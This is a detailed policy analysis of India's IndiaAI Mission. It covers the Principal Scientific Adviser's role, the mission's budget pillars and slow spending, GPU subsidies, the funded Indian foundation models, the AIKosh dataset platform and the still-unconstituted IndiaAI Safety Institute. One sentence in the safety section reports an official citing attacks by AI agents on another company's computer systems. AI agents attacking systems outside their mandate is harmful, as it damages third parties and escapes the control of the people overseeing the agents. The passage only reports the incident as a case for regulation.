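# India's Principal Scientific Adviser, the IT ministry and the IndiaAI Mission: who advises, who funds and who decides

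## The adviser's office, the ministry and the origin of the mission

The IndiaAI Mission is the Indian government's five-year programme for artificial intelligence. The Union Cabinet approved it on 7 March 2024 with an outlay of Rs 10,371.92 crore, about 1.25 billion US dollars at the time, to pay for computing power, Indian-built models, datasets, training, startup finance and work on AI safety. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs it. A separate body, the office of the Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA), advises the Prime Minister and the Cabinet on science and technology, and has written a good deal about how India should handle AI. The present adviser has written that his office developed the mission. The office's influence varies across the programme. Its advice on a given part may have come before the ministry acted, repeated what the ministry was already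 doing, or been ignored.

Indian budgets are stated in crore, or tens of millions, so the outlay is roughly 104 billion rupees. A lakh is one hundred thousand. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is the chip on which developers train and run most AI models. A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many uses.

### An adviser without a budget line, a ministry with one

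The PSA's office dates from 1999, when A.P.J. Abdul Kalam became the first adviser. The physicist Ajay Kumar Sood now heads it. *Strengthening Science-Policy Interface*, by Sood, Lingayat and colleagues, describes the office's "singular mandate" as giving the Prime Minister and the Cabinet evidence-based advice on all matters of science, technology and innovation. Most of that advice passes through the Prime Minister's Science, Technology and Innovation Advisory Council (PM-STIAC), which the government created in 2018. The council assesses a problem, draws up a roadmap and gives it to decision-makers.

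The office has some programmes of its own, such as a rural technology network that works through seven of the Indian Institutes of Technology. Its closest involvement in other bodies' spending is through the Empowered Technology Group, where it helps ministries and public enterprises align their technology plans and reviews large technology purchases. Sood and colleagues describe this work as evaluation and guidance, and mention no power to release or withhold funds.

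The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser can only make recommendations on regulation. In his foreword to *Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) for India and the World* (2025), an issue of the office's magazine, Sood describes a concept note in which the office called on the government to develop AI regulations, standards and ethical guidelines. The office also publishes white papers on AI policy, but on its mission page, *Artificial Intelligence*, it cautions readers not to treat them as its formal policy positions.

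MeitY can act on its own authority. According to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), a parliamentary review of the ministry's budget, MeitY makes and carries out national policy on information technology, electronics and the internet, and administers the Information Technology Act of 2000 and other cyber laws. Its budget for 2026-27 is Rs 21,632.96 crore, which includes a line for the IndiaAI Mission. In April 2026, MeitY issued an order creating the AI Governance and Economic Group to coordinate AI policy, with the IT minister as chair and the PSA as a member.

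IndiaAI, which spends the mission's money, is much lower in the hierarchy than its name suggests. It is an "independent business division" of the Digital India Corporation, one of the autonomous bodies that MeitY funds. IndiaAI answers to the corporation, which answers to the ministry, and the PSA's office has no part in this line of authority.

### What the Cabinet approved

The government's announcement, published that day on the Prime Minister's website, PMIndia, named IndiaAI as the implementing body and divided the mission into seven components, usually called pillars, but gave no figure for any of them. The split became public only in December 2024, nine months later. Mint noted that the government had not disclosed it before. The table is based on MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament.

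| Pillar | Purpose | Rs crore | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Compute Capacity | 10,000 or more GPUs through public-private partnership, and a marketplace for AI services | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| IndiaAI Innovation Centre | Indian multimodal models, and foundation models for critical sectors | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| IndiaAI Datasets Platform | A single point of access to non-personal data | 199.55 | 1.9% |
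| IndiaAI Application Development Initiative | AI applications for problems that ministries and states put forward | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| IndiaAI FutureSkills | AI courses up to doctoral level, and data labs in smaller cities | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| IndiaAI Startup Financing | Funding for AI startups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Tools, checklists and governance frameworks for responsible AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
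| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| **Total** | | **10,371.92** | |

Compute, models and startup finance together receive about 82% of the outlay. Safe & Trusted AI, the pillar that includes the IndiaAI Safety Institute, receives one-fifth as much as overheads. Its small budget does not by itself prove neglect, because checklists and research grants cost far less than GPUs, but it does limit how much the pillar can do. The mission runs for five years, except that FutureSkills is funded for eight.

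### What the ministry has spent

An outlay is a ceiling, and the government allocates the money year by year. Each financial year, which runs from April to March, has up to three figures. The budget estimate is the allocation at the start, the revised estimate is the finance ministry's correction during the year, and the actual is what MeitY spent. The Standing Committee's report gives all of these figures for the mission, along with the amounts MeitY requested.

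| Rs crore | MeitY's request | Budget estimate | Revised estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-25 | 551.75 | 551.75 | 173.00 | 19.24 |
| 2025-26 | 2,000.00 | 2,000.00 | 800.00 | 256.86 (to 31 December 2025) |
| 2026-27 | 2,000.00 | 1,000.00 | – | – |

In its first year, the mission spent 3.5% of its original allocation. By the end of December 2025 it had spent Rs 276.10 crore in total, or 2.7% of the five-year outlay. The website veda.ng, citing a Rajya Sabha answer of 13 February 2026, reports that IndiaAI had by then received Rs 400.94 crore, or 3.9% of the outlay. That figure counts money the division received, so it is not exactly comparable with the ministry's expenditure.

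MeitY told the committee that the early phase had gone into setting up institutions, consulting stakeholders and writing guidelines, and that work had since sped up. This explanation is plausible for 2024-25, since bidding for the largest pillar, compute, closed only on 28 November 2024. It is weaker for 2025-26, when the finance ministry cut allocations across MeitY's schemes because spending in the first two quarters had been low. MeitY named three schemes, including the IndiaAI Mission, as major causes.

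Slow spending also reduces later budgets. According to MeitY, the finance ministry bases each new budget estimate partly on past spending, and for 2026-27 it gave the mission half of what MeitY had requested. ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* highlighted the committee's complaint that MeitY had not made its case for funds. MeitY may not have pressed very hard for this scheme in particular. When the committee asked which schemes it had prioritised for 2026-27, MeitY listed five, including semiconductors, electronics components and cyber security, but not the IndiaAI Mission.

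The Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), a budget commentary from an Indian think tank, gives the same yearly figures and notes that they look low against the outlay. Even if MeitY spent the whole revised estimate for 2025-26 and the whole budget for 2026-27, the mission would have used about Rs 1,819 crore by March 2027, under 18% of the outlay, with three of its five years gone. The finance ministry has so far had the most say over the mission's pace, with MeitY applying to it for funds.

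### Three claimants before 2024

The idea of a national AI mission predates the PSA council's interest in it. In August 2017 the government appointed a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence for India's Economic Transformation, which reported on 19 January 2018. It recommended an inter-ministerial National Artificial Intelligence Mission to coordinate AI work across India, according to the government statement in SCC Online's *Finalisation of National Artificial Intelligence Mission*.

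On 8 February 2018 the Committee of Secretaries, which brings together the most senior civil servants, asked NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, to write a national AI strategy. In March a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2018) raised the question of how the task force's work would fit with NITI Aayog's larger role. NITI Aayog published a discussion paper on 4 June that picked five sectors: healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and transport. MeitY meanwhile appointed four AI committees of its own, as SCC Online's *Finalisation of National Artificial Intelligence Mission* (2018) also records. One of them was to identify national missions. PM-STIAC took up AI after all of these bodies, making it one of its missions in October 2018.

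By 2019 NITI Aayog and MeitY were in a dispute over money for their overlapping AI plans. Hunt (2019), in *Indian government intervenes in battle over AI roles*, reported that the Expenditure Finance Committee, which vets large spending proposals, had cleared Rs 7,000 crore for NITI Aayog. NITI Aayog planned 20 centres for applied AI, five centres of research excellence and a cloud computing platform named AIRAWAT. MeitY had sent the same committee a rival proposal for a Rs 400 crore national AI programme. MeitY objected to the overlaps at an inter-ministerial meeting in August, according to Entrackr, an Indian business news site.

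The government then turned to the PSA. In October 2019, according to Analytics India Magazine, it formed a four-member panel to remove duplication and specify which agency would do what. K. VijayRaghavan, the adviser at the time, chaired the panel, which also included the chief executive of NITI Aayog and the secretaries of MeitY and the Department of Science and Technology. Hunt and Entrackr both rely on one story in The Economic Times, which quoted an unnamed official, so the reports are less independent than they seem. They do agree on the chair, the members and the task, and the only denial in Hunt's account is on a separate point, from a senior NITI Aayog official who said there was no tension with MeitY.

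No account of what VijayRaghavan's panel recommended seems to have reached the public, and the panel may never have produced a written report. Later events favoured MeitY. All seven pillars went to a division under that ministry in 2024, and AIRAWAT, once part of NITI Aayog's plan, is now at the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, which MeitY also funds. A ruling by the panel could have produced that result, but so could four years of ordinary bargaining between departments, and there is no evidence to show which explanation is right.

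### Did the PSA's office develop the mission?

Sood and colleagues list an "Artificial Intelligence Mission" among the national initiatives that the PSA's office has developed, alongside the National Quantum Mission, the National One Health Mission and One Nation One Subscription, a scheme that gives researchers shared access to journals. They later call the India AI Mission "PM-STIAC-led". Sood himself heads the PSA's office. The article is undated but cites a June 2025 magazine issue, so it was written more than a year after the Cabinet's decision.

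The Cabinet gave the work to IndiaAI, the IT ministry (MeitY) holds the budget, and MeitY's ministers answer for the mission in Parliament, so it is inaccurate to say that the adviser's office "led" the mission.

The word "developed" is harder to test because the authors use it loosely. They include One Nation One Subscription in the same list, but later credit the original proposal to an inter-academy group. They are also much more specific about other missions than about the AI mission. For One Health, they write that PM-STIAC conceived the approach, the government approved it on 1 January 2024, and the PSA's office held consultations to build a framework for work across ministries. Their paragraph on the AI mission covers its aims but cites no meeting, paper or proposal through which the office shaped it.

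Elsewhere the office claims less. Its AI mission page credits the Cabinet with approving the IndiaAI Mission and records only that PM-STIAC identified AI as a mission in October 2018. In a September 2025 magazine foreword, Sood writes that the Government of India launched the programme and gives his office a "thoughtful role" in guiding India's AI journey, chiefly on regulation. The shared name probably causes some of the confusion. The council's 2018 mission was meant to build core research capability with universities and industry, while the Cabinet's 2024 mission buys computing time, funds models and finances startups. The office's web page presents both under one heading, so an author working from it could confuse the two.

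The government's accounts do not support the stronger claim. Neither the PSA nor PM-STIAC appears in the Cabinet announcement or in MeitY's answer of December 2024. Their absence from the announcement is weak evidence against the claim, since governments seldom use press releases to credit the people who drafted a proposal. The law firm Fox Mandal's *Furthering Innovation* (2024), a client note from the day after the approval, describes the mission as in line with the recommendations of working groups that the government had set up earlier. It does not identify the groups, so it is unclear whether anyone from the PSA's office sat on them.

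The adviser's office did give early advice on AI. PM-STIAC put AI on its list of missions more than five years before the Cabinet acted, and in 2019 the government reportedly trusted the then PSA to arbitrate between the two bodies competing for the programme. But the 2017 task force had proposed a national AI mission nine months before the council took up the subject, and no public document links the council to the seven pillars, their budgets or the choice of MeitY to run them. It remains unproven whether the Cabinet was following the office's advice in March 2024.

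## How the mission provides computing power, models and data

Private cloud companies own the GPUs that the IndiaAI Mission offers to researchers and startups. The government chooses the companies, uses competitive bidding to set their prices and pays part of each user's bill. Teams building Indian foundation models get computing time on more generous terms. A public repository called AIKosh gives developers datasets for training models.

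### From a provider's bid to a user's bill

On 16 August 2024, MeitY invited cloud companies to apply. Smaller firms objected in September that the terms were too restrictive, and the ministry lowered the minimum turnover for bidders, according to Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission*. Nineteen companies applied. They offered 18,693 GPUs against a target of 10,000, according to MeitY's 2025 answer to the Rajya Sabha, *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities*.

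Each company bids an hourly price for each type of chip. The lowest bid, known as L1, sets the rate for that type, and other companies can match it. By March 2025, companies had offered 14,517 GPUs at L1 rates, which averaged Rs 115 an hour, according to a ministerial answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025). More than a fifth of the GPUs in the January total were not yet on offer at those rates.

The government then pays up to 40% of an eligible user's bill. At the average rate of Rs 115, a full subsidy covers Rs 46 and the user pays Rs 69. *Transforming India with AI* (2025), a briefing from the government's Press Information Bureau (PIB), gives a later figure of Rs 65. Both averages include cheaper chips. For Nvidia's H100, which many developers use to train large models, Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) gives an L1 price of around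 Rs 140, or Rs 84 after a full subsidy. That is still below global rates, which Jain (2025) puts at more than Rs 200 in *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure*, a white paper from the PSA's office.

Startups, small businesses, researchers, students and government bodies can apply. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) reports that a researcher needs an h-index of at least 5 (five papers each cited at least five times) or an equivalent record. A startup needs official recognition, which is open only to firms with turnover of up to Rs 100 crore. IndiaAI also asks for AI experience and either Rs 50 lakh in annual revenue or Rs 1 crore in funding. Those thresholds would exclude many new companies, although the portal has a separate category for early-stage startups.

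An applicant logs in with a government digital identity and, once officials have verified the documents, submits a project proposal with a draft bill and a subsidy request. According to Takshashila, requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours receive automatic approval each month. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, so 5,000 GPU-hours would run eight GPUs for about 26 days. Larger requests go to the Program Monitoring and Evaluation Committee.

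### How much of the pool is in use

The pool of promised GPUs grew quickly. It passed 34,000 on 30 May 2025, according to PIB's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), and reached about 38,000 by December. Jain also reports 1,050 TPUs, which are AI chips designed by Google. By May 2026 Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, had told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, that the exact count was 38,231 GPUs. Officials describe these GPUs as "onboarded", which means that a company has agreed to procure and supply them, so the count does not show how many are running.

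Prasada told Parliament in August 2026 that the government had approved 15 providers and 237 projects and sanctioned 93.18 lakh GPU-hours of subsidised computing, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Business Standard counted 14 providers in October. The government had also ordered its own system for a data centre in Delhi, with a capacity of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 billion billion calculations per second). This may be the secure cluster of 3,000 GPUs that Jain had earlier said was under construction for sensitive government work.

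After the portal had been open for about 17 months, the government had sanctioned a total of 93.18 lakh (9.318 million) GPU-hours. The full pool of 38,000 GPUs, running without pause, supplies 912,000 GPU-hours a day and could deliver that total in a little over ten days.

That comparison exaggerates how idle the pool is, because the 93.18 lakh hours probably leave out the foundation-model teams. At Rs 115 an hour, the full price of those hours is about Rs 107 crore. The *Number of Our Users* page on IndiaAI's compute portal lists a total subsidy allocation of about Rs 1,326 crore, more than 12 times as much, so the two figures cannot cover the same users. Takshashila's count of 15,114 GPUs in use in February 2026 also suggests that the hours leave out some users, since that many GPUs would use 93.18 lakh hours in 26 days.

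If the August figure does omit the teams, the subsidy for the other 237 projects is at most about Rs 43 crore, under 1% of the compute budget. Nearly all the rest of the allocation would then be for a dozen model builders. The Rs 1,326 crore is a commitment rather than a payment, as the whole mission had spent only Rs 276 crore by the end of 2025.

The small number of users also points to weak demand. *Advancing Indigenous Foundation Models* (Jain and Thakur, 2026), a later white paper from the PSA's office, reports that the portal had 305 users in January 2026. Researchers and academic institutions were the largest group, with 114, followed by government bodies, with 58. Government bodies had a larger share of approvals, with 78 of the first 190 approved projects, by Prasada's figures, against 46 for startups and small businesses outside the early-stage category.

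Takshashila considers the portal heavily underused and suggests that bureaucratic hurdles may be the cause. Cost may also matter, since a user with the full subsidy still pays 60% of the bill. The best GPUs may be in short supply even while others sit idle. Business Standard (2026) spoke to startup executives, researchers and cloud companies, and reported unresolved questions about how to allocate scarce high-end chips.

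In October 2026 a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". In response, the government agreed to help providers by letting them sell computing time to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates, as the industry had asked. In a new bidding round for 10,000 more GPUs, it will also buy five years of GPU time itself and allocate it as applicants come forward.

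The second change moves the risk of low demand from the companies to the state. Ten thousand GPUs running for five years supply 438 million GPU-hours, which would cost about Rs 5,040 crore at Rs 115 an hour, more than the mission's entire compute budget of Rs 4,563 crore. The ministry must therefore expect a much lower price for long contracts or intend to buy only some of those hours.

### Paying for Indian models

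MeitY called for proposals to build foundation models in January 2025. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, hoped to have an Indian model ready within six months, according to IANS's *India likely to launch its own safe, affordable AI model*. Jain and Thakur report that 506 proposals had arrived by April and that the government selected among them through expert evaluation. It chose four companies in the first phase, beginning with the Bengaluru startup Sarvam AI, and eight more teams in September.

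These 12 teams are working on 20 approved proposals. Twelve proposals are for large multimodal models, which handle combinations of text, images and sound, and eight are for small language models, which cost less to run.

Accounts differ on how much of the teams' computing costs the mission covers. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* quotes a person familiar with the scheme as saying the government covers the full cost of computing for foundation models, and the 40% limit applies to other work. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* puts support for model builders at up to 40% of GPU costs. Jain, using data from the mission, writes that credits and funding cover up to 25% of compute costs, in a mix of 40% grants and 60% equity.

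The first two accounts and part of Jain's would be consistent if the government provides all the computing time, treats 40% of its value as a grant and takes a claim on the company's shares for the other 60%. The 25% figure still does not fit this explanation.

The support was not free for Sarvam, at least. In return for GPU time, the company issued debentures to the government, a form of debt that in this case must later convert into shares. Free Press Journal, citing The Economic Times, expected the debentures to convert into a 1-2% stake during a funding round that valued Sarvam at about $1.5 billion, which would make the stake worth $15 million to $30 million. The teams keep the intellectual property in their models. Jain and Thakur expect the models to become available through AIKosh for others to build on, and several teams have promised open-source releases.

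The table compares the teams' plans with the models reported. The plans are as listed by Jain and Thakur, and the reports of models are from Jain and Thakur, ANI and Business Standard. Sizes are in billions (B) or trillions (T) of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

| Team | Plan | Launched or released by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | Models for Indian languages, 30B and 105B | Both |
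| Soket AI | Multilingual text model, 120B | EKA-1 |
| Gnani AI | Speech model, 14B | A speech-to-speech model |
| Gan AI | Text-to-speech model, 70B | None named |
| Avataar AI | AI avatars, up to 70B | Varya, a video model |
| BharatGen (IIT Bombay and partners) | Multilingual and multimodal models, 2B to 1T | Param-1 (2.9B), plus speech and document models |
| Fractal | Reasoning model, up to 70B | Vaidya 2.0, for medicine and science |
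| Tech Mahindra | Model for Hindi and its dialects, 8B | Project Indus (8B) |
| ZenteiQ | Science and engineering models, 8B to 80B | Dhir 2B and Dhir 5B |
| GenLoop | Small models for 22 languages, 2B | None named |
| Intellihealth | Model for brain signals, 20B | None named |
| Shodh AI | Model for discovering materials, 7B | None named |

The last column may include models other than those the companies promised the mission. Gnani, Fractal and Tech Mahindra launched models around the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, but Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) listed all three in November among companies that still had models to release over the next 12 to 15 months. ZenteiQ's two releases are both smaller than the smallest model in its plan.

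The government met Vaishnaw's six-month target almost two months early, when BharatGen launched a multilingual model on 2 June 2025. BharatGen's Rs 235.16 crore of funding came through a technology hub at IIT Bombay that was separate from the mission, and it joined the mission only in September. Sarvam launched its 105-billion-parameter model, which it had trained from scratch, a year after the call for proposals.

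There is little evidence of how good the models are. An unnamed official told Business Standard that some had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models, but did not name a model or a test. When Avataar launched Varya in June 2026, its chief executive said that it generated video 27 times faster and more cheaply than leading models, according to The Pioneer's *India won't be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026). This is the company's own claim, and it does not cover the quality of the videos.

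Suitable tests exist. Jain and Thakur describe more than a dozen Indian benchmarks and evaluation tools, including MILU, which covers 42 subjects in 11 languages and draws on regional examinations, and Indic-Bias, which checks for stereotypes about 85 Indian identity groups. Jain and Thakur give no scores for any of the models the mission supports.

Sarvam's business shows that Indian models do not yet meet all of its customers' needs. In November 2026 the company opened Token Factory, a service that sells access to its own model and to Chinese ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI. The launch set off an online backlash because Sarvam had been a leading advocate of Indian independence in AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026). The government denied that the company had misused mission support, and Sarvam said the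 service ran on GPUs it had bought with private money, according to Amar Ujala's Hindi report *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026). Officials are considering whether to tell critical government departments to avoid foreign frontier models, which would guarantee Indian developers customers regardless of how their models performed in tests.

### AIKosh

AIKosh, which opened in March 2025, is a catalogue of datasets and ready-made models, with a protected workspace for testing them. Contributors can require permission before anyone uses their data. Inc42's *Govt Launches Compute Portal & AIKosha To Supercharge India's AI Ambitions* also lists a feature that scores datasets.

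In December 2025 the platform held 5,722 datasets and 251 models from 54 organisations, by Jain's count. By February 2026 it had 10,021 datasets and 279 models, according to Jain and Thakur. The number of datasets had risen by 75% in about two months. Contributors include government bodies, companies and universities. For example, Soket AI has added text for training models in Indian languages, and IIT Gandhinagar has added a collection named Triveni.

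Use was modest in the first year. PIB reported 385,000 visits, 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads by December 2025, an average of fewer than five downloads per dataset. The official figures do not break downloads down by dataset, so a few popular collections may account for most of them. The figures also leave out the quality scores, which makes it hard to judge whether the data added during the sudden growth is good enough for training.

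The mission's compute budget is 23 times its budget for datasets. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues that these priorities should be reversed. He writes that computing gets cheaper every year without India's help, that GPUs are close to scrap within about eight years, and that India's real advantage is its many languages.

The low demand for GPUs supports his case. But cheaper chips in 2030 are of little use to a team that needs to train a model now, and the large allocation to model builders suggests some teams do. His comparison also understates public spending on language data because it leaves out Bhashini, a separate government programme that creates text and speech datasets in Indian languages.

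### What the adviser's office recommended

Jain's white paper is dated 29 December 2025, nine months after the compute portal and AIKosh opened. It mainly proposes treating computing power, data and models as digital public infrastructure, the Indian term for shared systems that many services build on, such as the Aadhaar identity system and the UPI payment network. Jain wants the government to start with simple parts, such as directories, common standards for describing data, and access rules. It would then add harder ones, such as ways to use data without moving it to a central store and a way to coordinate computing capacity across providers.

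| Jain's recommendation | Position in December 2025 | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable shared computing for small firms and researchers | Portal open since March, with 38,000 GPUs | Little |
| Digital public infrastructure for AI, built in phases | MeitY's November guidelines already called for linking AI to such infrastructure | An order of work, and a single design joining compute and data |
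| Incentives for private bodies to contribute data | AIKosh had 54 contributing organisations | Support for rewarding contributors |
| More regional AI data centres through public-private partnerships | Private firms already supplied the GPUs and had planned sites in smaller cities | A regional emphasis |
| Efficient cooling and mixed power sources | Some states had renewable-energy rules for data centres | A concern outside the mission's seven pillars |
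| Wider use in farming, education, health and public services | The mission had approved 30 applications by July | Little |

Most of this restates existing policy, as Jain acknowledges. He credits MeitY's governance guidelines of November 2025 with the three central aims of better data, affordable computing and links to digital public infrastructure, and traces the idea of a shared "AI commons" to NITI Aayog's 2018 strategy. He adds the sequence of steps and the proposal to connect the compute and data platforms.

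Jain also warns that a badly designed access system could create new bottlenecks for smaller institutions, and he calls for fewer administrative hurdles. Takshashila made a similar complaint about the compute portal less than two months later. Jain gives the number of GPUs in the pool but not how many were in use, so the ministry could not tell from his paper how serious the problem was.

MeitY's later decisions do not clearly follow his advice. AIKosh grew quickly after December, but it was already growing. The officials who explained the new bidding terms in October 2026 said the permission to sell abroad came from an industry request, and none of them mentioned the white paper. The changes they described help providers earn more but do not make it easier for users to apply. The ministry may still build the common system that Jain proposed, but its largest new commitment is to buy more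 of what the existing portal offers.

The office's second paper on the mission, by Jain and Thakur, came out in March 2026, after MeitY had chosen all 12 teams. It urges a specific emphasis on small language models, which the ministry had already invited in its call for proposals 14 months earlier. Its argument for India-specific benchmarks is more useful to a government considering whether to steer its departments towards Indian models. The November 2025 guidelines had already encouraged such testing, but Jain and Thakur explain how common tests could help officials compare models before buying them.

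## The safe and trusted AI pillar and the IndiaAI Safety Institute

The mission's smallest pillar, Safe and Trusted AI, covers work on testing AI models and limiting their harms. Its budget is Rs 20.46 crore (about 2.5 million US dollars), or 0.2% of the mission's outlay. The pillar pays universities and companies to build tools for checking AI systems. It also includes the IndiaAI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government announced in January 2025. The government describes its approach to AI safety as "techno-legal", meaning that developers build legal requirements into a technical system so that the system enforces them. The PSA's office published a white paper on this approach a year after the institute was announced.

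### The projects

IndiaAI chose the first eight projects before it had a safety institute. MeitY listed them in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), a written answer to the Rajya Sabha dated 20 December.

| Theme | Institutions | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Machine unlearning | IIT Jodhpur | Making generative foundation models forget chosen data |
| Synthetic data | IIT Roorkee | Artificial data that reduces bias in datasets |
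| Bias mitigation | National Institute of Technology Raipur | Reducing bias in healthcare systems |
| Explainable AI | DIAT Pune, Mindgraph Technology | Explainable, privacy-preserving AI for security |
| Privacy | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) | Machine learning that protects private data |
| Ethical certification | IIIT Delhi, TEC | Tools for assessing a model's fairness |
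| Algorithm auditing | Civic Data Labs | ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for participatory audits |
| Governance testing | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, TEC | Track-LLM, which covers transparency and risk in large language models |

Machine unlearning addresses a gap between data law and how models work. If a person withdraws consent, a company can delete their record from its dataset, but a model already trained on it may still reflect it. Retraining from scratch without the record would solve the problem, but this is very expensive for a large model. Researchers are looking for cheaper ways to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on the data.

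Judging by their titles, only the Jodhpur and Amrita projects focus on large generative models. Most of the others concern fairness, privacy or explanation in AI systems of any size. The second round focused more on testing. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) lists the round's themes as watermarking and labelling, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress testing and deepfake detection.

Selection was slow. In March 2026, more than a year after the second call, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) still listed eight projects as under way and the rest as under evaluation. By October there were 13, according to Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, quoted in Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). The five additional projects probably came from the second round.

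If IndiaAI spent the pillar's whole budget on those 13 projects, each would receive about Rs 1.6 crore. The government has put Rs 500 crore into a single AI centre of excellence at IIT Madras. Computing need not take up much of a safety team's grant, since Rs 1 crore buys roughly 119,000 hours on an H100 at the mission's subsidised price. Salaries and access to models that foreign companies control are more likely to limit the work.

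### An institute still awaiting its constitution

In 2024, MeitY consulted representatives of industry, universities, civil society and international organisations on the institute's scope and how it should operate. In December, Derek O'Brien, a member of the Rajya Sabha, asked whether the institute would be an adviser rather than a regulator, and how the government would choose its members. Prasada replied with an account of the mission's seven pillars and a paragraph on the consultation, but answered neither question.

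Vaishnaw announced the institute on 30 January 2025. Its purpose was to enable researchers and developers to build tools, frameworks and processes for AI safety, according to *Media Interaction on IndiaAI's safe & secure indigenous AI model* (2025), a notice from the government's National e-Governance Division. IndiaAI describes a hub-and-spoke model, in which the hub is a small centre within the mission and the spokes are universities, research bodies and companies that take on projects under the pillar. IndiaAI had already selected the first eight projects, so the institute began with spokes but no established hub.

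Its intended duties became clearer in November 2025. Ravindran, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *India AI Governance Guidelines*, the framework that a MeitY committee drafted, propose that the AISI should:

- test and evaluate AI systems for risk;
- draft standards, evaluation metrics and testing methods;
- advise policymakers and companies, and train officials;
- supply risk assessments to the new bodies that would coordinate AI policy.

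They class the institute as an advisory body and leave enforcement to the regulators of each sector, which answers O'Brien's first question. Their list includes no power to demand access to a model or stop its release. The institute would therefore need developers' cooperation for any test that requires more than public access.

Official accounts disagree about whether the institute fully exists. In his foreword to the guidelines, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, wrote that the mission "has instituted" it. Three months later, the Takshashila Institution report *State of AI Governance, 2025* (Goswami, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reported that efforts to establish it were ongoing. In October 2026, Shrivastava said that the mission would add safety projects after the institute was formally constituted. He helps run the programme that houses it, so his remark is the best evidence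 of its status. For its first 20 months, the AISI seems to have been a label for part of IndiaAI's work, with no separate legal standing.

That would explain why so little is known about the institute's resources. The mission's budget has no line for it, so its money presumably comes from the pillar's allocation. Its staff numbers are not public. The drafting committee included Kalika Bali, an adviser on safe and trusted AI from IndiaAI, but nobody listed as representing the AISI. The institute's known partners are the institutions running the projects. Ravindran and colleagues recommend that it represent India in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but their recommendation does not establish that India is a member.

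The institute's known output consists of the pillar's projects. Neither New India Samachar's account in March 2026 nor Shrivastava's remarks in October mention an evaluation of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models. The institute was still waiting to be formally constituted, so it is unlikely to have published such an evaluation.

### The dispute over frontier models

The Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (1 October 2026) treats the institute as something India still lacks. It describes such institutes as organisations that test models for risk and develop the science of measuring it. It warns that if India waits, other countries will define AI safety for the developing world and India will be left with their definitions.

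A week later, Mayank Vatsa, who studies AI at IIT Jodhpur, made a related complaint that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". This is too strong if safety includes bias, which the Indic-Bias benchmark already covers. It is more persuasive for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, because they are not the stated subject of any of the first eight projects.

In its defence, the government says India has different priorities. In September 2026, amid calls abroad for a pause in AI development, IT ministry sources said that India would not slow down because it focuses on applications for ordinary people, while the concerns were about frontier models. Rediff's *India Prioritises People-Centric AI Amidst Global Pause Calls* (2026) also reports that the government acknowledged safety risks and was tightening its incident-reporting rules. The guidelines similarly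 call for regulators to govern the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

There is a good case for this division of labour. Laboratories abroad are unlikely to check whether a diagnostic tool works equally well for patients in Raipur, but Indian universities already have people who can do this. IndiaAI promised research based on Indian datasets and suited to the country's social and linguistic diversity. Spreading the work among existing teams also costs less than building a large central laboratory.

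The argument is weaker where Indian applications run on foreign models. A company that builds a farming adviser on an American or Chinese model takes on that model's faults, including any that appear only under deliberate attack. When Shrivastava called for regulation and guardrails, he cited two cases involving frontier models, Anthropic's restricted model Mythos and attacks by OpenAI's agents on the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He wants India to take part in international talks on safety rules, and said the United States and China should not settle those rules between themselves. An Indian institute with its own test results would have more to offer in those talks.

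### How DEPA for AI Training works

The guidelines illustrate the techno-legal approach with the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), an Indian system for sharing data with permission. DEPA began in finance, where a customer who wants a loan can let a lender see particular bank records by issuing a consent token, a digital record of what the customer has agreed to share. The system passes on only the data that the token covers, so, in the guidelines' words, "digital architecture enforces what law requires".

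DEPA for AI Training adapts the financial version of DEPA, which handles one person's data with that person's consent, for building AI models. It handles data in bulk after the provider has removed identifying details, according to Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026). The framework has four parts: a data exchange platform, electronic contracts, a secure data environment and differential privacy.

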